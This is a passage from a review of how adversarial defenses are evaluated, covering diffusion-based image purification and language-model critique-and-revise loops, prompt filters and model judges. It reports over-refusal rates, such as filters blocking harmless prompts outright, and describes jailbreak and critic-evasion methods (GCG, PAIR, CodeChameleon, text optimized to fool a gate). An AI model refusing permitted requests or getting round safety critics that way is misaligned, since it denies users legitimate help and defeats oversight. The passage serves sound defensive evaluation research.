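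Averaging over a defense's randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs, which is already large. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and averages 16 runs at each. Against the defense that is 407 times slower than its classifier, attacking one image takes as much computation as about 650,000 ordinary predictions, not counting the backward passes. Croce and colleagues had to cut that defense's batches from 512 images to 50 to fit the test on one GPU, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the defense. When they ran it with a fixed random seed, accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness was contributing about two points.

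### A transfer attack made mostly of clean images

The SODEF result shows that a respected tool can give a misleading number. SODEF's designers ran AutoAttack on the defended model. They also ran transfer attacks, in which they attacked the classifier alone and then gave the resulting images to the full defense. This is a reasonable check when gradients are hard to get. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails to fool a model.

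The classifier under SODEF withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so at least 539 of the 1,000 images transferred to SODEF as attacks were untouched photographs, as were those the classifier had mislabeled from the start. The rest were barely over the decision boundary, because AutoAttack doesn't make a wrong answer more confident, and a slight change in the model could easily reverse these errors. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for SODEF on the transferred images, which looks like a gain of seven points.

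They then attacked every image and kept the altered version whether or not it had fooled the classifier. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the classifier's own accuracy. The same default had made two of the other defenses look more robust than they were. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) later reduced SODEF's accuracy to 49.28% by computing the gradient directly through the defense.

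### The recommendations

Croce and colleagues turn these cases into advice for testers:

1. Transfer attacks from the underlying model and from other models, including the attempts that failed.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defended model is more robust than the model alone.
3. Run strong white-box attacks on the full defense, with several loss functions and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, try several approximations, including ones that use the intermediate steps.
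5. If the defense is random, average over the randomness or fix the seed.
6. Always build an attack for the particular defense, and be suspicious if it does no better than a generic one.

They also ask authors to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation.

Later papers have followed this advice unevenly. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, a 2025 paper on protecting the image-and-text model CLIP, assumes in its main results that the attacker doesn't know about the defense, though an appendix describes an attack that may break the defense. *ATAC* (2025), which presents another defense for CLIP, tests it against attackers with full access, including to the threshold that decides when to correct an image. One of these attacks deliberately triggers the correction in order to exploit it. An attacker could try the same on a language model's critique-and-revise loop by writing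 a prompt whose draft is sure to fail the gate, so that the reviser revises it.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses one to clean suspect images. It adds enough noise to drown the attacker's changes, then has the diffusion model remove it:

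```
x_noisy = √α · x' + √(1−α) · noise
x_clean = denoise(x_noisy)
```

A smaller α means more noise. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points above the best comparable adversarially trained network. They also tested an adaptive attack. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so they estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward through the process.

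That estimate was too inaccurate to give a strong attack. Lee and Kim instead took gradients through a shortened version of the denoising, with fewer and larger steps. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the gradient through the full process by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating each step on the way back, which takes more time but less memory. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier programs that did this, including rounding that kept the backward steps from matching the forward ones. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used full gradients and scored each finished attack on many fresh random draws.

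| Tester | How the test of DiffPure worked | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Treats purification as returning its input | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Gradient of a shortened process | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Full gradient, 200 steps | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Full gradient, average of 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full gradient, majority of 10 draws | 39.45% |
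| Kassis and colleagues | Full gradient, attacker wins if any of 10 draws fails | 17.19% |

The classifiers and test images differ somewhat, so small gaps between rows mean little. Better gradients account for most of the fall from 81% to about 45%. The last two rows differ only in how they count success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that scoring a single draw understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. Du and colleagues object that counting an attack as successful at the first unlucky draw can overstate its strength. The right count depends on whether the attacker can retry. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot usually can, while someone who plants an instruction in a web page may get only one chance.

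Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested how much of DiffPure's protection comes from randomness by giving the attacker the exact noise. Their versions of DiffPure kept much of their robustness if any of the noise stayed secret, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. Apparently, the denoising removed little of the attack, and the noise mainly kept the attacker from finding the best direction in which to change the image.

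MimicDiffusion, a later variant, starts from pure noise, so the suspect image affects the result only by guiding the process. It reported 92.67% accuracy under attack, but the original test had failed to compute the guidance's gradient. With the gradient restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%, counting an image as a failure if any of 128 draws failed.

They also replaced the per-pixel limit with a measure of visible similarity and made smooth changes across neighboring pixels. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.13%, even with a majority vote. A person would still see the same picture, but the threat model is different, so this result doesn't replace the 39.45%. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% accuracy for standard diffusion purifiers under this attack. Its own iterative purifier did considerably better, but so far only its designers have tested it.

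These evaluations still take a lot of compute. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a weakened diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs, starting from only 64 images.

### What carries over to language loops

A tester should attack the generator alone, with the same effort, before attacking the whole loop. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a 10% attack success rate (ASR) is due to the loop or the generator. The loop could even raise the ASR, because the reviser also reads the attacker's text and might turn a refusal into a harmful answer. This comparison is less certain than it is for images because language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. If the tester searches harder for attacks on one system than on the other, the loop can appear to help when it hurts, or the reverse.

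Evaluations should also count a defense's extra computation and require it to outperform defenses that use less. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, made this comparison for an AI agent that shops from images of web pages. A diffusion purifier kept 85.0% accuracy under attack, while simple treatments such as JPEG compression kept at most 40.0% when they reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. The attackers in that test knew the agent's model but not the defense. For a critique-and-revise loop, the natural comparison is the generator alone with the same computing budget. It might use that budget for longer reasoning, which may itself change how well it resists attack.

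Croce and colleagues hoped that a slow defense might have an advantage if attacking it took even more computation than running it. That could hold for an attacker who runs his own copy of a critique-and-revise loop. In a hosted chat service, however, the operator pays for every critique and rewrite, including those the attacker causes.

Fixing the random seed helps a tester tell how much of a critique-and-revise loop's protection comes from its corrections and how much from randomness. If an attack works much better against a known, fixed seed than against fresh draws, randomness was providing much of the protection, and an attacker with enough retries can overcome it. If the attack fails even with the seed fixed, the tester learns less than from the same result on an image defense, because changing one word of a prompt can produce an entirely different draft, while an image defense with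 fixed noise usually responds smoothly to small pixel changes.

The identity approximation doesn't carry over to critique-and-revise defenses, because a reviser should change a harmful draft a great deal, whereas a purifier should return nearly the same image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the approximation is already imprecise for them. Attacking only the last step is a more promising shortcut. A tester can hold a draft and critique fixed, search for prompts that mislead the reviser, and then try them on the whole loop.

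Tests on text also depend on a judge, often another language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a defense with an output filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while failing on prompts that both the filter and the judge get wrong. A critique-and-revise loop is especially prone to this error because it rewrites each answer until it passes a check by a model much like the judge.

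## What the authors of critique-and-revise defenses tested

By 2020, nearly all designers of image defenses were testing their own work with attacks tailored to the defense. Designers of critique-and-revise loops have mostly used other people's existing jailbreaks, usually written for models without a loop. To judge how informative such a test is, a reader needs details such as where the attacks came from, who decided whether they had worked, and whether anyone checked how the defense affected harmless requests. Abstracts rarely include these details.

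### Forum jailbreaks

Gallego took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520, and put a jailbreak before each one. Other researchers had scraped these jailbreaks from internet forums. The model Llama Guard 2 then labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Defense | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| Loop with one model in all three roles | 79% | 10% |
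| Loop with a separate critic | 54% | 4% |
| Merged model, no loop | 88% | 79% |
| Merged model with the loop | 21% | 0% |

The plain loop barely helped Mistral but stopped most of the attacks on Mixtral, probably because a stronger model writes better critiques and follows them more reliably. Merging alone lowered Mistral's attack success rate by three points but raised Mixtral's by nine, so Gallego's remark that the merged models are more robust even without rewriting is true only of Mistral.

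No attack in this test targeted the critique-and-revise loop. People had written the forum prompts to get past a chatbot's own training, so any effect on the critic or reviser was accidental. Gallego leaves automatically generated jailbreaks to future work. The 0% for Mixtral therefore means one collection of existing prompts stopped working.

Another experiment suggests that the defense works better against familiar attacks. Gallego fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the loop's rewrites so that it would answer safely without running the loop. Its ASR was 2% with the jailbreak templates used in training, 6% with templates held back from training, and 10% with a different kind of attack that puts a sample exchange in the prompt. (For the merged model, all three figures were 2%.) These rates are low, but nobody searched for a prompt that would beat the fine-tuned model.

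To check for side effects, he ran the merged models on general benchmarks. Mistral's average score rose from 55.0 to 60.6, and Mixtral's hardly changed. But he ran these tests without the loop. The loop rewrites every answer, and the critic's instruction presupposes that the answer is harmful, so harmless requests are where one would expect damage.

### When the gate is also the judge

Kim and colleagues used a wider range of attacks. Of their 619 prompts, 392 combine seven published jailbreaks with 56 harmful questions. Another 220 came from two automatic methods: GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The last seven distract the model with another task, such as translation. They sampled repeatedly to collect 2,623 answers per model. GCG is a strong optimization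 method, but Kim and colleagues do not describe any search that included the critic or the reviser.

One round of the critique-and-revise loop cut the attack success rate on Starling-7B from 74.1% to 2.0%. Three other defenses that need no training left it between 47.9% and 55.0%.

The trouble with this comparison is that the cost model, which serves as the gate, is also the judge. Kim and colleagues count a final answer as a successful attack if its score is positive, which is the same test that sends a draft to revision. Write s_t for the score of draft t. After T rounds, the reported rate is

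```
ASR_T = P( s_0 > 0 and s_1 > 0 and ... and s_T > 0 )
```

If the cost model wrongly passes a harmful draft, the user receives it and the evaluation counts it as a successful defense. The result therefore hides the cost model's mistakes, and every extra round adds another chance for one. Suppose the reviser is useless, so every draft is harmful, and the cost model misses each one with an independent probability of 10%. The reported ASR would be 90% without the loop and 0.9^11, or about 31%, after ten rounds, although the user gets a harmful answer every time. The competing defenses did not have this advantage because they could not consult the judge and try again.

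Random mistakes by the cost model can't explain the whole drop. It classifies about 96% of answers correctly on a standard test set, and only about 3% of the drafts it flagged were still positive after one revision. The revisions must have changed most answers considerably. The reported ASR doesn't distinguish answers that became harmless from answers that only gained a feature that lowers the score, perhaps a warning at the top. Scoring the same answers with a second judge, unrelated to the gate, could have given at least a rough idea of how many were of each kind.

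Kim and colleagues gave the cost model only the answer to score, because it had rated some safe answers as harmful when the jailbreak was included. They also cut off every answer at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the count would miss any harmful content that came later.

Kim and colleagues tested helpfulness only on safe answers to jailbreak prompts. After one round of the loop, a reward model's average helpfulness score fell from 4.47 to 4.18 on Starling and rose from 5.01 to 5.44 on Zephyr. Neither change measures how often the gate sends a harmless answer to revision, or how much worse the answer is afterwards. They also asked three people to compare the helpfulness of answers from two models, but dropped the results because the raters' agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

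### A reviser that obeys the attacker

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at the revision step, where most of their failures occurred. In a typical case, the jailbreak included an instruction to begin the answer with an eager phrase of agreement. Although the critique was correct, the reviser followed that instruction and continued with the harmful answer.

They responded by putting the user's prompt and the draft inside JSON (a data-exchange format) or program code, to make the reviser treat the jailbreak as material to work on and not as an instruction. They took the idea from attackers, who use the same formats to draw a model's attention away from a harmful request. With JSON, the ASR after one round was 0.5% on Starling and 1.8% on Zephyr, compared with 2.0% and 5.3% for the unformatted loop. After ten rounds, Zephyr's ASR was 0.1%, compared with 1.4% without the formatting.

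This is probably the most useful finding in the early papers, because it identifies a weakness and an easy way to fix it. But the evidence for the fix is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Kim and colleagues diagnosed the problem and measured the improvement on the same set of jailbreaks, using the same cost model for scoring. None of the prompts came from someone who knew about the formatting and was trying to write text that the reviser would still treat as an instruction.

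### Two designs from 2025

In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) have the model check its answer while writing it. Every 32 tokens, the defense compares how likely the model is to call the text so far "harmless" or "harmful". If "harmful" is more likely, the defense deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed and generates again from there.

Their abstract gives a fall in ASR from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That figure comes from a single set of harmful requests. Against eight published jailbreak methods, with checks continuing to the end of the answer, the results on the same model vary enormously. AutoDAN fell from 72.9% to 0% and GCG from 73.9% to 15.8%, but CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a coding task, fell only from 96.4% to 60.5%. (The text of the paper puts every method below 30% after eight rounds, but the table has 70.7% for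 CodeChameleon at that point.)

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can back out only of what it recognizes as harmful. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 31.5% of the CodeChameleon attacks still succeeded, while PromptGuard, a separate filter that reads only the prompt, stopped them all. However, a filter can stop every attack by refusing harmless prompts too. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of published defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Prompt Guard let no attack through but had an over-refusal rate of 100%.

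The self-checking model did about as well as before at summarizing, arithmetic and general knowledge. Those tasks rarely look dangerous, so they are an easy test of whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. XSTest is harder because its 250 harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

To save time, Phan and colleagues also trained a small predictor that estimates, from the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, how many checks an exchange needs. Requests that look benign get few or no checks. An attacker who knew this would attack the predictor first, because fooling it removes most of the later checks.

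*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three stages. The model first summarizes what the user wants and refuses if the purpose is clearly harmful. Otherwise it drafts an answer, examines the draft without the prompt, and scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that a jailbreak has worked. The defense releases the draft if the score is below 0.3, refuses the request if it is above 0.7, and revises the draft if it is in between.

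Four published attacks had a 0% success rate on two 7B models. A fifth, Papillon, succeeded 5% of the time on one model and 8% on the other. Zhao and colleagues built most of these attacks from 150 AdvBench scenarios. Even for prompts of the same kind, zero successes in 150 independent trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

They also tried Siege, in which an attacking model holds a conversation of several turns and writes a stronger prompt after each reply. The attacking model has no information about the three stages, but it reacts to what gets past them. This makes Siege closer to an adaptive attack than a fixed list is, so its results are better evidence than the 0% success rates. Siege succeeded 14% of the time against SafeBehavior and 72% to 96% of the time against four other defenses.

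Zhao and colleagues then ran the stages separately. The attack success rate, averaged over the five published attacks, was 6% with the intent check alone, 3% with the draft check alone and 10% with revision alone. The two checks together, without revision, reduced it to roughly zero. In this experiment, revision added no measurable safety beyond the two checks, though it may still spare users some refusals.

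The test on harmless requests used 150 borderline scenarios generated by GPT-3. SafeBehavior's false-positive rate was 0%, but the undefended models also scored 0%, and no competing defense exceeded 8%. The scenarios were probably too easy to reveal differences between the defenses.

### Defenses that learn from attacks

Attackers may adapt to a fixed defense, so some designers let the defense change in response to attacks. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, set two agents against each other. An attack agent analyzes and rewrites the jailbreaks that failed, while a defense agent analyzes the ones that succeeded and rewrites the safety instructions. After ten iterations, the operator installs the final instructions as an ordinary system prompt, so no critique loop runs when a user asks a question.

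The method deliberately resembles adversarial training, and its evaluation includes attacks from the attack agent. The contest between the attack and defense agents, which was the new idea, contributed little on either GPT-3.5 or Mistral-7B. On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate over ten test settings fell from 40.7% to 0.5%, but the first version of the safety instructions, which the defense agent wrote before the attack agent took part, had already reduced it to 0.9%. On Mistral-7B, the first version reduced the average from 75.6% to 57.3%, and after ten iterations of the contest it was 58.5%.

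The attack agent's own prompts also varied in quality. On undefended GPT-3.5 they worked 8.5% of the time, less often than the prompts the agent started from, so the 0% on the defended model is weak evidence. On Mistral they worked 91.7% of the time before the defense and 79.7% after it. Zhou and colleagues concede that they assumed "a relatively static adversary model". They used GPT-4o to judge the final results and a different model during the game, which avoids the circularity in the cost-model experiment. They also tested the defense's effect on harmless requests and found that GPT-3.5 refused 55.0% of the XSTest prompts with the defense, up from 32.5% without it.

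*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defense that adds rules after deployment. A classifier labels the format of each incoming prompt, such as nested role-play, and retrieves up to two stored rules about that format. One agent decides how strictly to respond and another writes the answer. A reflection agent then scores the answer for harm from 1 to 10 and writes a new rule if the score is 7 or more. The critique comes too late to change that answer, which the user has already received, but the new rule can block later prompts in the same format.

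The evaluation starts with an empty memory and counts the early failures, which is fairer than filling the memory with the test attacks beforehand. Hu and Hooi also run the reflection agent on the system's own model but use a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, to measure the attack success rate (ASR). The two use the same scoring rubric, so they may share some errors, but the defense cannot simply rewrite a response until it passes GPT-4o-mini's evaluation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR for CodeChameleon fell from 57.0% to 1.4%.

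Each test streamed prompts from a single attack family in a fixed order. On Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the first batch of 20 prompts brought the ASR near zero for the rest of the stream. One would hope for this result when the later attacks share a format with the earlier ones. An informed attacker would change the format, or would try to get the classifier to label the prompt benign, because the system doesn't retrieve or learn rules for prompts with that label.

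Hu and Hooi claim that the defense withstands an adaptive attack that combines several formats to avoid triggering the rules. They repeat this in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, but they don't describe the attack's design or report any numbers for it, so readers can't assess the claim. They also claim that over-refusal doesn't increase as the memory grows, but on XSTest they measured a rise from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had seen all four attack families (from 9 to 24 of 250 prompts). They attribute the increase to the classifier rather than the memory, but either way the system refuses more harmless prompts.

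The newest of these systems, *GuardrailAgent* (2026), also builds its knowledge from feedback. It detected 93.9% of attacks drawn from more than ten known families. The ASR may differ from the remaining 6.1%, because the model may refuse a prompt that the detector missed. The detection rate also covers only attacks that were already catalogued.

### A defense that names the attackers it did not face

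*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that inserts punctuation into the user's prompt, at positions chosen by a genetic algorithm, to disrupt the exact wording that many jailbreaks depend on. It has no critic and no loop, but the paper's description of its test is more relevant here than the design.

They distinguish an attacker who doesn't know there is a defense, one who knows there is a defense but not its rule, and one who knows the rule and can optimize against it. Their experiments use fixed attacks and so cover only the attacker who doesn't know about the defense. They acknowledge this and explicitly decline to claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

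Reš and colleagues ran 22 attack types on 33 open models and found that the defense helped modestly. They scored every answer from 0 to 10, where 10 is full compliance with the harmful request. With the defense, the average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. A random search was one of the attacks that remained most effective, with a median score of 8 even against the defense. An attacker can rerun that kind of search with the defense in place, so the result is a warning about what an informed attacker might achieve.

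On 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora, the helpfulness score fell from 8.62 to 8.35. Llama Guard, a competing defense, reduced the average harm score to 1.30, far below AlcaTRAz's 4.48. But it also reduced the helpfulness score on the same Quora questions to 1.10, which means it blocked almost everything in this setup.

As in the cost-model experiment, the same model shaped the defense and judged it. Gemma 3 12B guided the genetic algorithm and scored the final test. Reš and colleagues chose Gemma by comparing 15 candidate judges with five human annotators on 1,104 examples, and they kept the training and test prompts separate. They acknowledge that the defense could still exploit the judge's quirks. The risk is smaller than in a loop that runs its judge on every answer, because the punctuation rule is fixed before the test.

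### What the static results are good for

The table sets the seven evaluations side by side.

| Defense | Attacks | Aimed at the full defense? | Judge | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Forum jailbreaks | No | Llama Guard 2 | Not tested with the loop running |
| Kim and colleagues | 619 prompts, some from automatic search | No | The cost model that also serves as the gate | Not tested |
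| Zhou and colleagues | Published attacks, plus prompts from their attack agent | Partly | GPT-4o | Over-refusal on GPT-3.5 rose from 32.5% to 55.0% |
| Phan and colleagues | Eight published methods | No | Results tables name none | Little change on ordinary tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five published methods and a multi-turn search | Only the search, which reacts to replies | Definition of ASR names none | No false positives on 150 easy cases |
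| Hu and Hooi | Four published families | Claimed, without design or figures | GPT-4o-mini, separate from the defense | Over-refusal rose from 3.6% to 9.6% |
| Reš and colleagues | 22 published types | No, and they say so | The model that guided training | Helpfulness fell from 8.62 to 8.35 |

A successful static attack proves that a defense is vulnerable, whoever wrote the attack. Static attacks are enough to show that plain self-critique fails to protect Mistral-7B and that a model checking itself every 32 tokens remains open to CodeChameleon. Static tests can also show that a defense makes things worse. In *SoK*, Aligner, a model that rewrites another model's answers, raised the ASR from 2.5% to 23.8% and over-refusal from 8.0% to 16.4%. An extra rewriting step can evidently turn some refusals into harmful answers.

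Low attack success rates suggest only that the defense will stop people who copy known jailbreaks and give up when those fail. Operators may care a great deal about stopping them, since copying a prompt takes no skill. The same tests also help designers compare versions of a loop and find the step that fails, as the work on revision did. But they provide little evidence of how the defense would fare against someone who has read the paper, because every prompt was fixed before its author could have learned about the critic.

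The gap between those two kinds of attacker could be small for a good defense, but none of the seven papers gives the figures needed to tell. A few other designers have tried to measure it by attacking their own checks. For example, *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) includes prompts written with the defense's structure and internal judge in mind.

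## Tests in which the attacker also targets the critic

To mislead a critic, a user has to get text to it. The table traces how that can happen in a critique-and-revise loop.

| Step | Text the user writes | Text the user can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The prompt | None |
| Critique | The prompt, if the critic reads it | The draft |
| Gate | The prompt, if the gate reads it | The draft, and the critique if the gate uses it |
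| Revision | The prompt, in most designs | The draft and the critique |

An attacker who can only influence the text the critic reads can do nearly as well as one who controls it directly. Hiding the prompt from the critic doesn't keep the user's words away from it, because a generator that follows instructions will often include particular wording in its answer when the user asks. If the loop runs again, the critic and the gate receive the revised answer, including any of that wording that remains.

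With one round of revision, a harmful answer can reach the user in three ways:

```
P(harmful answer released) =
    P(draft is harmful, gate passes it)
  + P(gate stops the draft, revision is harmful, gate passes it)
  + P(gate stops both, fallback releases a harmful answer)
```

The third term is zero if the fallback is a refusal. A test of a critic that only blocks measures the first term. An evaluation of a full loop must also cover the second, which includes prompts whose drafts the gate reliably stops but whose revisions follow the attacker's instructions. Kim, Yuk and Cho found most of their loop's failures at that step. The second term also includes harmless answers and refusals that become harmful when revised.

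A critic that reads only the prompt judges text written entirely by the user and can't see the generator's answer, so it may pass a disguised request that the generator then decodes. If the critic reads only the draft, the user's words reach it only through the generator, but some drafts are impossible to judge without the request. "The second one is stronger" could be about glue or poison. A critic that reads both has the most evidence, but the attacker can target it through either the prompt or the draft. It isn't obvious in advance which arrangement is safest, so a tester has to try every route the design leaves open.

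### Designers who attacked their own critic

Brown and colleagues tried all three arrangements on several pairings of generators with critics that can only block. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and first used GCG against the generator alone.

They then attacked the critic as well, using text optimized to mislead it. They either added this text to the prompt or got the generator to include it in the draft. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent for two models, each serving as both generator and critic. Where they tried several attacks through the prompt, the table gives the result for the strongest.

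| Critic reads | Model | No critic | Attack on generator only | Critic attacked through the draft | Critic attacked through the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Vicuna-7B | 95 | 0 | – | 59 |
| Prompt | Llama-2 | 45 | 0 | – | 27 |
| Draft | Vicuna-7B | 95 | 0 | 67 | – |
| Draft | Llama-2 | 45 | 1 | 21 | – |
| Both | Vicuna-7B | 95 | 3 | 21 | 49 |
| Both | Llama-2 | 45 | 2 | 6 | 44 |

The most striking result is for Vicuna with a draft-only critic. When the attack targeted both components, the generator complied with 67% of the requests, and the critic stopped none of those answers. The rate fell from 95% to 67% because the generator complied less often when the prompt also had to include text for the critic. A better prompt could presumably recover part of that difference.

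When the critic also read the prompt, attacks through the draft succeeded much less often, falling to 21% for Vicuna and 6% for Llama-2. But the attacker could then also target the critic through the prompt, which succeeded on 44% of requests for Llama-2. That was the best of three attempts (the others reached 35% and 20%), and it is one request short of the 45% with no critic. So for Llama-2, the critic that read both the prompt and the draft was weaker against its best attack than the critic that read only the draft.

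Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can send unlimited queries to the combined system and infer the critic's verdicts, but who can't see the weights. Their attacks used more access than that, because GCG needs gradients, and computing those requires the weights of the critic or of a close copy. A GPT-4 critic, whose weights they did not have, let through at most 10%. That could be because the attack lacked gradients or because GPT-4 is a better critic, and the experiment can't separate the two.

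Answers counted as harmful if they contained no refusal words, so a garbled or useless answer counted as a successful attack. This probably inflates all the figures in the table, so the comparison between columns is more reliable than the absolute levels.

When the Vicuna critic read only the prompt, it flagged 2 of 100 harmless requests, but it flagged 91 when the same requests ended in a meaningless string of exclamation marks. Some of its success against GCG may therefore come from flagging strange-looking text, which wouldn't help against a readable jailbreak.

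Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are not the strongest possible and say they meant them as baseline demonstrations. They also claim that their critics held up better than commercial moderation tools under the attack through the draft. But their Vicuna critic let through 67%, more than Google's Perspective tool (51%) or Microsoft's Azure tool (64%).

Restricting what a checker reads has worked better elsewhere. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defense against instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. The defense's checking modules see only limited context. Raising the attackers' budget from 200 to 500 queries per case made them more successful against earlier defenses but not against this one, which *AttriGuard* attributes to the restricted context. However, the designers ran these attacks themselves, and an attack through planted text is harder than a jailbreak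 because the user isn't helping it succeed.

### Four tests of one prompt filter

In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a second model as a filter, which reads the prompt while the generator writes its answer. The system releases the answer only if the filter finds nothing wrong. One version of the filter looks for the harmful part of the prompt, and another first summarizes what the user wants. Wang and colleagues trained both versions from Llama-2-7b on labels produced by GPT-4. Like the critic in the previous experiment, the filter can only block answers.

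They tested the trained filters in four ways, which differ in what the attacker can use.

| Target of the attack | What the attacker used | Success means | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | Replies from the complete system | The filter passes the prompt and the generator complies | 27% |
| Generator and filter, each in turn | Gradients of both in one attack, queries to each in two others | The filter passes the prompt and the generator complies | 32% |
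| The filter alone | Gradients or queries | The filter passes the prompt | 9% |
| The filter, by prompt injection | Direct view of the filter's outputs | The filter passes the prompt | 21% |

The attack on the whole system is the most realistic for a hosted chatbot. Wang and colleagues used three black-box methods, including PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites the prompt after each reply. For comparison, they had also run a static test, in which they used the same methods against the generators alone and then tried the finished prompts on the defended system. With GPT-3.5 as the generator and the filter that looks for harmful parts, PAIR's success rate rose from 7% in the static test to 22% when it attacked the whole system, and that of LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates human-written jailbreaks, rose from 3% to 17%. With Llama-2 as the generator, neither rate changed by more than a percentage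 point. The filter still helped a great deal, since PAIR succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-3.5 alone, but the static test had understated PAIR's success rate against the defended system by about a factor of three.

In the second test, Wang and colleagues report that three attacks had an average success rate of 19.3% against the filter version that looks for harmful parts and 2.3% against the version that summarizes the user's intent. The strongest attack, GCG, fooled the generator in 43% of cases and also got past the first version of the filter in 32%. GCG succeeded in 4% of cases against the second version.

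The second and third tests gave inconsistent results. An attack on both models succeeds only if it gets past the filter, so at least 32% of the prompts in the second test did. Yet GCG succeeded only 8% of the time against that filter alone, which can't be harder than fooling both models. Unless the requests differed greatly, the attack on the filter alone was poorly tuned, and its low success rate is little evidence of robustness. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one on an image classifier is the same kind of warning sign.

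As in the previous experiment, answers without refusal words counted as successes when the generator was involved. On 805 ordinary requests, GPT-3.5 answered 97.7% alone and between 94.8% and 97.5% with the trained filters. Those requests don't resemble harmful ones, so the filters could reduce the answer rate more on borderline requests.

Newer filters have been tested against attackers who receive the filter's feedback. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that three such attacks succeeded, on average, about 40 percentage points less often against its filter than against Llama Guard. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gave a version of PAIR the detector's numerical score after each attempt. The attack succeeded on more goals with more attempts, reaching 11.11% of them after nine rounds. The evaluation didn't include an attacker with access to gradients.

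### Model judges under attack

A critic that scores drafts does much the same job as the model judges that researchers use to grade answers. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a framework called RobustJudge to test 15 attacks and eight defenses on 13 judge models. The attacker writes the answer being graded and tries to get it a higher grade than it deserves. The judges graded the quality of translations, summaries, code and mathematics, so the results apply to safety critics only by analogy.

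The strongest attack was a fixed combination of simple manipulations that needed no search and no access to the judge. On translation, it improperly raised the score in 94.55% of cases. When the judge had to choose between the doctored answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51.06% of the time. The 94.55% figure can make the attack seem more harmful than it was, because it counts any rise in score that a change in quality doesn't explain, however small. GPT-5's scores moved improperly in 82.82% of cases across seven attacks, but the average shift was about 1.2 points out of ten. A gate that compares a score with a threshold would fail only when the shift moved the score across the threshold.

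The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under one attack, Mistral-7B failed to prefer the reference translation 37.5% of the time with one set of published instructions and 96.25% with another. Li and colleagues then improved the instructions step by step, using a different judge model, and Mistral's rate fell to 14.17%. This is encouraging because operators can easily change a critic's instructions, but it also means that an attack result holds only for the exact instructions tested.

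None of the eight defenses did well on every measure. Breaking the text into unusual tokens gave the lowest attack success rate, 16.79%, but preserved only 29.67% of the judge's normal usefulness. Asking another language model to look for manipulation let 27.33% of attacks succeed and accepted two thirds of the honest answers. Larger or more deliberate reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

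Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defense is in place and optimize against it, or attackers who adapt over several turns of a conversation. Both omissions matter for a critique-and-revise loop because a user can see what gets through and try again.

### Tests with and without a reviser

Brown and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, *SelfGrader* and *Beyond the Prompt* all studied checks that pass or block text. RobustJudge covers only grading. The attacks in these studies can show that a critic misses harmful text, but they don't test the reviser.

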